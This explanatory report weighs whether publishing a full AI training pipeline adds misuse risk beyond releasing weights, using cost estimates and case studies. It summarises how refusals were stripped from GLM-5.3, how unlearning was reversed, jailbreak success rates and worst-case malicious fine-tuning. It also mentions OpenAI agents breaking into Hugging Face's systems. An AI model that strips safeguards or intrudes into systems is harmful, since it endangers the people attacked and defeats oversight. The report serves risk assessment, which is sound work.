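# Does releasing a full AI training pipeline add misuse risk beyond releasing the weights?

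## What does a full training pipeline contain, and how is added risk measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by passing an input through billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release "open weights", which anyone can download and run. A smaller group also publishes the training text, the training software and settings, and usually copies of the model saved during training. This is a full pipeline release, and researchers call the resulting model fully open.

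Arguments about misuse have mostly concerned the weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that research and policy turned only recently to the other components, such as training data and code. How much these components would help someone who wants a harmful model depends on what each lets that person do that the weights do not.

### From raw text to finished model

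Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, the corpus. A well-documented example is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and computer code. A "midtraining" stage follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering, and then a final stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

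Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Olmo 3 went through supervised training on worked examples, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Developers usually also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

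Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. It needs no permission once the weights are public. The NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported to the White House on open weights, found that fine-tuning a model typically takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one.

### What each component adds

The final weights and a short piece of inference code are enough to run a model, study its internals and fine-tune it. Some developers also publish the base model, the version from before post-training, which recipients can use as a starting point.

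A corpus lets outsiders train another model of any size or design. They already do this with data from the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes datasets alongside its Nemotron models. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), two Nvidia collections of specialised and instruction-style text, repeated between three and six times, make up 12.7 per cent of the training mix. *EngGPT2* (2026) reuses one of these collections. Nvidia produced that synthetic collection with the help of Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose weights are public. Weights can therefore partly substitute for a corpus, because a good model can generate training text. They are a much weaker substitute where the missing text covers something the model never learned.

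People can also read and search a corpus without training a model, and with the right tools they can use it to explain a model's behaviour. The release that accompanied *OLMo* (2024), Ai2's first model in this line, included software for reproducing the order of the training data and seeing which documents the model was trained on at each step.

Data filters and processing code turn raw material into the training corpus. They remove duplicates and score quality, and some developers also use them to exclude hazardous subjects. The code reveals what the developer tried to keep out, which can't be seen from the corpus alone. Another team can also change the filters and run them again on the raw sources.

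Training code and settings spare a recipient much of the trial and error. One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how much the software adjusts the weights at each step. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel for the supervised stage of Olmo 3's post-training, running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Anyone who repeats the run can skip that search. Logs and evaluation code help less, but a recipient can use them to check whether a new run is on track.

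Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the model from partway through training. Researchers use them to study how a model changes as it trains. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, uses about forty checkpoints of Olmo 3 from all three stages of base training. Developers can also continue training from a checkpoint on different data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that Nvidia took a smaller Nemotron model after 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion with a set of legal texts mixed in. Its average score on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, was 74.7, compared with 64.6 without those texts. Nothing in the method is specific to law. But both versions started from the same checkpoint, so the comparison measures the value of the data, not of having the checkpoint. Someone with only the finished base weights could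 train those further too, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would do.

They might do somewhat worse, because developers generally lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it fell a hundredfold over the final 5 trillion tokens, just as Nvidia switched to its best data. Someone with a checkpoint from before that decline could use different data in this final stage. Some checkpoints also come with optimizer states, the running averages that the training software keeps for every weight. These let a run resume almost as if it had never stopped, but lacking them is only a minor obstacle because the software can build the averages up again.

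Post-training data is small compared with pretraining data, but it accounts for much of a model's specialised skill. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) accompanied Nvidia's release of a full kit for olympiad mathematics: two specialised checkpoints, the worked proofs used for fine-tuning, the problem set for reinforcement learning, and the training recipe. The checkpoints alone give a recipient a model that is good at proofs, while the full kit also lets them train another model in the same way.

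### Which releases are full ones

The Olmo 3 release contains everything in this list except, perhaps, the documents that cleaning removed. Ai2 published the exact training mixes, the larger pools of already cleaned text from which it drew them (9 trillion tokens for pretraining), the processing and training code, the logs, the post-training data and all intermediate checkpoints. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry independently records that the base model's training data was released and that how that data was used is documented.

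On 30 November 2026 the same institute released Olmicro, five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters meant for research on modest hardware. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, mostly saved every 1,000 steps. It gives resuming a training run as one use of the checkpoints. The models' small size makes them weak tools for anyone, but also the cheapest way to learn how a whole pipeline works.

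Nemotron comes close to this standard but does not meet it. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised the weights, software, recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which Nvidia elsewhere described as most of the training data. The stated criterion is legal rights, not hazard. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model of 550 billion parameters, the published checkpoints are the base model, the post-trained model, a compressed version and a reward model used in training. No intermediate checkpoints are listed, although Nvidia's own experiments branched from several. Outside ratings also reflect the missing data. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched an openness index, it gave Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 a score of 67 out of 100. By December 2026 it scored Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 83, with two points out of three for access to data. Olmo 3, Apertus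 from the Swiss AI Initiative, and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models each scored 89, with full marks for data. The index awards no separate points for intermediate checkpoints, so a high score does not show that a release is full in the sense used here.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is at the other end. Alibaba published its post-trained weights but neither the base model nor the training data. Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with this weights-only model because the two are similar in size and strength. Meta also released little besides the weights of its Llama models, so the European Open Source AI Index objects to Meta calling them "open source".

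| Release | Weights | Pretraining corpus | Post-training data | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Base and post-trained | Yes, with source pools | Yes | All |
| Olmicro | Base only | Yes | Not applicable | 1,707 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Base and post-trained | Large part | Large part | None listed |
| Qwen 3 32B | Post-trained only | No | No | No |

### Measuring what a release adds

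*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) provides the standard way to think about the danger of an open model. It focuses on marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. For example, an open model that can describe a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if a search engine finds the same description.

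The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then examines the risk that exists without open models, the existing defences against it, and any evidence that open models increase it. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk and to set out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In two worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. Those verdicts describe the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to present ones, but the method is less dated.

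For a full pipeline release the method needs a different baseline. Kapoor and colleagues defined an open model by its weights and treated data and code as optional extras, so their comparison sets open weights against closed ones. But if the weights are going out anyway, the relevant comparison is with the same model released as weights only. Writing H for the expected harm, given everything else that is already public:

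added risk = H(weights + rest of the pipeline) − H(weights alone)

The framework allows this because it permits baselines other than the status quo. The NTIA similarly counted as marginal only the risks that future open weights would pose beyond those of weights already in circulation.

Measuring added risk against a release of the weights alone excludes anything a person could already do by fine-tuning the downloaded model. The baseline also includes whatever earlier releases made possible. Ettinger and colleagues say that Olmo 3's pretraining mix consists largely of the same types of sources as other open recipes, so a person who only wants a few trillion tokens of general web text gains little from one more corpus. Stronger weights-only models are part of the baseline too. If a published pipeline yields a model that is worse for an attacker's purpose than one already available for download,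 the attacker has little reason to rebuild it. These exclusions don't reduce the added risk to zero, and a small added risk wouldn't show that publishing the weights was safe.

Researchers can test the remainder by giving two teams the same goal and the same weights, giving one team the rest of the pipeline as well, and comparing the chip-hours, labour and money each needs to reach a given capability. The NTIA complained that evidence about the risks of open weights tends to arrive only after release, because most research uses models that are already out. Late evidence is a problem here too, since a published corpus is as hard to recall as published weights, but a developer can run the comparison privately before deciding whether to release the pipeline.

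### Three routes to extra risk

Releasing the training code, settings and corpus could add risk by making new models cheaper to train. People who could not otherwise train a purpose-built harmful model might then be able to. This matters only if such a model would be more useful for misuse than a fine-tuned copy of an existing one, and only if the released material was what those people lacked.

Releasing the full pipeline could also help recipients restore knowledge that the developer tried to keep out of the model. Some developers now remove documents on chosen topics, such as dangerous biology, before pretraining, in the hope that the model never acquires the knowledge. If the developer also publishes the removed documents, or a filter precise enough to locate them, restoring that knowledge may become much easier. Releasing only the filtered corpus poses a different and probably smaller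 problem.

The corpus may also enable harm without any model, in which case misuse requires no computing power for training. Trillions of tokens scraped from the web can include private information or dangerous instructions, and publishing the corpus puts this material in one searchable place.

### Who would use it

Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to state an attacker's resources because individual hackers and state-backed groups work differently. Solaiman and colleagues similarly argue that a released component is useless to anyone without the hardware, money and skill to work with it. For example, they say that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weights model from 2024, takes at least eight H100 chips, at an upfront cost of more than $200,000. Storage is much less of an obstacle, and they regard the Pile, an older public corpus of about 1.3 terabytes, as relatively easy to host.

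Someone working alone with a home computer and no experience training models can run a small model and perhaps fine-tune it with ready-made tools. Training code and checkpoints are of little use to such a person, though a searchable corpus might help more.

Small teams with machine-learning skill and a rented cluster are the most likely to benefit from a full release. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one eight-chip machine, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen, whereas Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips. These teams can afford the Olmicro runs but not the Olmo 3 run, and they have few staff to develop their own data processing. States and large companies can buy the chips and hire the engineers, so a published pipeline mostly saves them time.

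Access to data does not follow this ranking by wealth. Economists call the scarcest input the binding constraint, because making any other input easier to get changes little. Computing power may well be the binding constraint for most groups that want to train a large general model. But a state laboratory with its own unpublished results does not need a public corpus in its field, while a rich private group could have all the chips it wants and still lack the documents it needs.

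## What can people already do with the weights alone?

A published pipeline adds risk only if it lets people do something harmful that they could not do with the weights alone. People can already do a great deal with the weights of the strongest open models of 2026. Some of a developer's protections run only on its own servers, and the rest are in the weights, where anyone with a copy can change them.

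### Why safeguards do not survive a download

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining. If the corpus covers computer security or microbiology, the base model can discuss that subject, for good or bad purposes. Post-training teaches the model to refuse some requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Someone with the weights can therefore undo the refusals with a small adjustment, without having to teach the model anything about the dangerous subject.

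*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on an open-weights model that the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced in August 2026. Anthropic removed the model's refusals with about 2,200 GPU-hours of work, or roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). GLM-5.3 went from refusing more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests to refusing between 2 and 12 per cent, and its performance on science questions did not drop. Anthropic thought a team that had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. By comparison, Olmo 3 32B, a much smaller model, took almost 1.4 million chip-hours to train.

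Most misusers would not have to pay that, because other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, hardly needed modifying. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed, but also found that they allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

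Some developers try to suppress the knowledge itself through further training, known as unlearning. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A misuser could write that many examples by hand. Keeping a subject out of the pretraining corpus seems to hold up better, but no method is close to tamper-proof. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) mentions a recent preprint that found no current approach withstands every attack.

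Filters outside the model are even less of an obstacle. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. The screening and monitoring are separate software, which people who run the model on their own hardware can leave out.

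A company that hosts its model can also correct mistakes after launch. It can update the filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the service down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer that has released weights can do none of these things to copies on other people's machines. It can take down the download page and publish a safer version, but people who have the old weights can keep using them.

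None of this requires the training corpus, the processing code or the recipe.

### Worst-case tests by developers

Anyone can strip out a model's refusals, so testing the model as released shows little about what a determined person could do with it. OpenAI therefore tried to make its open-weights model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

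The researchers trained gpt-oss for harmful use in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both domains. OpenAI concluded that, compared with other open models, gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

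Zhang reports that on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Zhang interprets the study as showing that the release could add new biological capabilities, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own wording. The figures fit OpenAI's wording better, since a model that roughly matches others already available adds little. It is less reassuring that the available models were already close to expert level on this test in mid-2025.

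The study also suggests which parts of a pipeline would matter to a skilled attacker. OpenAI started from finished weights, so it did not have to pretrain a new model, and it used a purpose-built set of tasks, a training environment and very experienced staff. An outside team with the same weights would have to supply the rest itself. Published post-training tasks and environments for a dangerous subject might therefore help that team more than trillions of tokens of general web text.

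In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a broader assessment of two open-weights models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company mainly assessed whether the release would add material risk beyond existing open-weights models. This is Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk test, with other open models as the baseline. The company did not think it enough for Inkling to be no more capable than its rivals, so it also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, its customisability or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

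The company's own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. They also tested a wide range of harmful requests, including some in which the model could use tools, and paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weights models. Four outside organisations then looked for problems before release. FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, Scale AI general misuse, Handshake AI the treatment of vulnerable users, and Apollo Research behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study which, like OpenAI's, was meant to show the most harm the model could do. It concluded from all this evidence that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

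That conclusion depends on which other models were available at the time. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of models could all pass the same test even if each was slightly more dangerous than the last. A careless release by one company also makes the test easier for other companies' models to pass. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks after the Inkling assessment, so a developer that repeated the assessment today could include it in the baseline.

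Both companies were deciding whether to publish weights, so their results describe what people can do with the weights alone and don't show how much a corpus or recipe would add.

### Misuse on record

The clearest case of established harm involves images. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weights image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The people who modify them begin with a finished model. They may train it further on images of their own, but they do not have to rebuild it, so the developer's code and recipe are of little use to them. (Illegal images inside a training set are a separate problem, since they can do harm without any model.)

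People have also altered many language models. Bengio and colleagues cite analyses that found numerous open-weights models fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. These people also started with the weights and a small set of examples, but the source of the examples is less clear. Someone who reuses a published fine-tuning dataset is using part of a pipeline, though quite possibly a different model's pipeline.

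Criminals can also build tools on these models and sell them to people who could not set up a model themselves. After the release of GLM-5.2, Saxe predicted in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an underground market in access to open models would emerge, similar to the existing markets in malware and stolen passwords. Saxe expected other sellers to offer the software that turns a model into a hacking agent. This forecast doesn't show how common such services are, but a seller would need only weights, servers and some surrounding software. Sellers also have little reason to reveal which model they use.

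Misuse of hosted models is much easier to detect than misuse of downloaded weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic could find them because the activity passed through its own systems. Nobody can monitor the use of downloaded weights in a comparable way, so a count of known cases will understate misuse of open models relative to closed ones.

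### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai said the model was so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further testing and strengthening, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would make threats grow faster.

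Three organisations have since measured those skills. Vonk gives figures from Anthropic and CAISI, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives figures from Irregular, a security research firm.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, 56 of 410 |
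| Anthropic | Seizing control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview, 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score, 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score, 44.4% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Best result Irregular has recorded for an open model |

By Anthropic's figures, GLM-5.3 is almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April 2026, but by CAISI's it is well behind the best American models. Much of the difference comes from the scoring, since Anthropic counted only complete exploits and CAISI gave partial credit. Overall, CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight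 Models on Cyber?*, finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Anthropic also tested how easily attackers could bypass GLM-5.3's refusals. In simulated scenarios, simple techniques worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The cheapest technique required no change to the weights. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known browser flaw into a working chain of exploits with only 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

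Critics have pointed out that Anthropic profits from this argument. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to Anthropic's closed models, and that the report describes the model as having no meaningful safeguards but does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. Suspicion of such motives predates this dispute. In July, Lawfare relayed a claim from a source close to the Trump administration that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weights models every three to five months. Commercial interest is a good reason to want independent tests, but CAISI and Irregular, which do not sell rival models, also found GLM-5.3 to be the best open model at hacking that they had tested.

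How much harm follows from that is less clear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint US and UK test of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, as a sign that the threat may be smaller than feared. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. But that test was in July, and Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark make it poor grounds for reassurance now.

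Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold everyone feared, yet there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its weights came out. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument, but admits to being nervous about it and concedes that describing the situation as "fine" may understate the disruption. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to the page.

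The October disclosures are inconclusive because a rise in reported flaws doesn't show who found them or which model they used, and some of the rise comes from defenders doing their job. Fasano and colleagues accept that the same capabilities help defenders. Closed models can also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions triggered the closed models' security filters.

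Despite the disagreement, it is fairly clear that someone misusing GLM-5.3 needs rented data-centre hardware and either the weights or somebody else's altered copy. They do not need Z.ai's corpus or training code.

### Why the absence of pipeline misuse is weak evidence

In each of these cases, people started from finished weights. This partly supports the view that publishing the rest of a pipeline adds no misuse risk, since a hacker who can alter GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars has no reason to rebuild Olmo 3.

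But misusers have had little chance to use a strong model's pipeline. Lambert's (2026) lecture *Open Language Models* puts the makers of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM in the group that publishes only weights. It gives EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the Marin project as examples of developers that also publish data and code, and places Nvidia somewhere in between. Lambert's timeline of important open-weights models, from LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, includes nothing from the first four. Anyone who wanted the most capable open model therefore had to do without its corpus. That they did so is evidence that the weights were enough for what they attempted, but not that they would have ignored the corpus if it had been available.

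Poor detection weakens the inference further. Suppose investigators recognise a fraction *d* of the cases in which someone uses a published pipeline to build a harmful model. If *n* such cases occur independently, the chance that investigators recognise none of them is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If ten cases had occurred and each had a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting none would be about 60 per cent. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, it would be about 0.1 per cent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. It is probably low, because a group that trains its own model can keep it private, and downloading a corpus looks the same whether the purpose is research or harm. Altered copies of well-known models, by contrast, often appear in public under names that reveal their origin.

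The known cases also come from people who found what they wanted in existing models. Removing refusals gives access to whatever a model has learned, and the worst-case studies also trained models on harmful tasks. Neither method helps much if someone wants a capability that depends on specialised material no available model has learned. That person would have to find the documents and pay for the training, and the record of misuse so far offers almost no evidence of how much a published pipeline would help them.

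## Is computing power the main barrier to training a new model?

The people known to have misused open models started from finished weights. One explanation is that few people have the computing power to train a new model. A recipe is useless without the chips to run it, and people who can afford the chips can usually also hire engineers to work out their own recipe. Everyone else will modify an already trained model. On this argument, publishing the recipe, code and corpus changes the options of very few people.

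The claim that groups able to pay for chips can also hire engineers is weakest for small models. The chips for a small run can cost less than an experienced engineer's annual salary, so some groups could pay for the chips but not the engineers. For these groups, the argument depends on whether they have any reason to train a new model.

### Estimating the cost of a run

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run needs:

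FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so only that fraction counts toward the total.

An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision developers normally use for training. A well-run job achieves about 40 per cent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. One chip therefore performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600, or about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, in an hour.

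Suppose a team wants to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

That is roughly 16,000 H100-hours, or about $63,000 at $4 an hour. A team that rented 64 chips would finish in about ten days.

For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 800,000 H100-hours and $3.2 million. It is less than five times as large but costs 50 times as much to train, because it is also trained on about eleven times as much text.

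### What real runs have cost

Real runs take somewhat longer than the formula predicts. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose a mix of training text, gives the chip-hours for several small models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the training effort behind larger ones, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that was further trained on 200 billion tokens to adapt it to Southeast Asia. Ettinger and colleagues report how many chips each stage of training Olmo 3 32B used and how many days it took.

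| Run | H100-hours by the formula | Reported chip-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 130 | 233 | *LinMix* |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 1,300 | 1,700 | *LinMix* |
| 70 billion parameters, 200 billion extra tokens | 58,000 | 76,000 | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Olmo 3 32B pretraining, 5.5 trillion tokens | 730,000 | 977,000 | Ettinger and colleagues |

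The comparison is approximate because some of these runs used close relatives of the H100. The three larger runs took about 30 per cent more chip-hours than the formula predicts, partly because time was lost to interruptions. Ettinger and colleagues measured a speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, pretraining Olmo 3 would have taken about 780,000 chip-hours without interruptions. Adding 30 per cent to the two worked examples raises their estimated costs to about $82,000 and $4.2 million.

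Post-training also adds to the cost, and took about nine of the 56 days spent training Olmo 3 32B. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. At $4, it would be $5.5 million. Ai2 then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce an improved version, which would add about $450,000 at $4 per chip-hour. These figures exclude the experiments that led to the recipe.

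Strong open-weights models cost more to train, but not enormously more. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them on each token, so pretraining it on 15.5 trillion tokens took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $8.3 million.

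The largest closed models take far more computing power to train. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 70 million H100-hours, or $280 million at $4 an hour, and some 4,400 times as much computing as the 6.9-billion-parameter example. Extrapolating from past releases, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computing used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, so the biggest runs of late 2026 are probably well above 10²⁷ FLOP.

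A small budget can pay for training a complete model, but often not a very useful one. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens in 2024, took nearly three times as much computing as the 6.9-billion-parameter example. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25 per cent. Epoch AI judged it about as capable overall as a 1.5-billion-parameter Alibaba model that anyone can download for free. Later recipes give better results for the money, but a group with $100,000 would still be competing with free models that cost millions to train.

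### Why retraining is usually pointless

The same formula shows why people prefer to modify existing weights. For a model of a given size, the cost of further training relative to training from scratch is just the ratio of the token counts:

cost of fine-tuning ÷ cost of retraining = new tokens ÷ original tokens

Suppose someone wants to teach a 32-billion-parameter model a new style of answer or a new subject with 100 million tokens of text, the equivalent of several hundred books. One pass through that text takes about 13 H100-hours and costs $53. A collection a hundred times larger would take about 1,300 hours and cost $5,300. Training the model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens would cost 600 times as much as training it on the larger collection.

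Real projects need several attempts and some testing, so these figures are lower limits. But the gap is large enough to remain even if a project wastes a lot of computing power. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, roughly a seventh of what training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch would take.

Fine-tuning still takes less computing power than training from scratch, even when people want to change a model substantially. The team that adapted the 70-billion-parameter Llama model spent about 76,000 chip-hours on it. By the formula, training a model of that size from scratch on as much text as Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on would take about 1.6 million chip-hours. The adapted model also kept the benefits of the original developer's much larger budget.

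Retraining makes little sense for the kinds of misuse that people have already carried out, such as removing refusals or specialising a model for fraud or hacking. It would cost far more and probably produce a weaker model. Even someone who could get the chips and easily afford a $63,000 run would have no reason to do it.

### When existing weights are not enough

If the developer filtered a subject out of the training corpus, removing the model's refusals will not supply the missing knowledge. Someone would have to find the missing text and either train the existing model on it or train a new model on a corpus that includes it. Training the existing model is much cheaper if it works, so training a new one is attractive only if the filter's effects are unusually hard to reverse.

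Small specialised models are another exception. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) assume in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that most dangerous capabilities will first appear in large general models, but they mention specialised biological models as a possible exception. By their figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same period. On today's chips, that would be about 70 H100-hours, or less than $300. At that price, computing power is hardly a barrier, and a group is more likely to lack suitable data or people who know what to do with it.

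Someone may also want a design for which no weights exist. The model might have to handle a kind of data that no released model accepts, or run on a device too small for any of them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in a network but not its layout. However, engineers can often alter the layout of an existing model and then train it further. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a version of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron that the company made this way from a 405-billion-parameter model. Nvidia trained the altered model on 65 billion tokens of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and 88 billion tokens of continued pretraining. Together, that is less than 3 per cent of the text used to train Olmo 3 32B. A new design therefore requires training from scratch only when it has little in common with any existing model.

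Fewer people fall under these exceptions than under the general case, but they are the people for whom a published pipeline could matter. The exceptions also tend to involve smaller models, which require the least spending on chips.

### Chip prices in 2026

The worked examples assume $4 an hour, close to what a customer without a long contract would have paid in the autumn of 2026. On 7 September an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but the price of the H100, which dates from 2022, rose because companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer models were renting old ones instead.

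Ordinary list prices were higher. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October. Its price for the B300, a much newer chip, rose from $7.85 to $9.50.

| H100 price per hour | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
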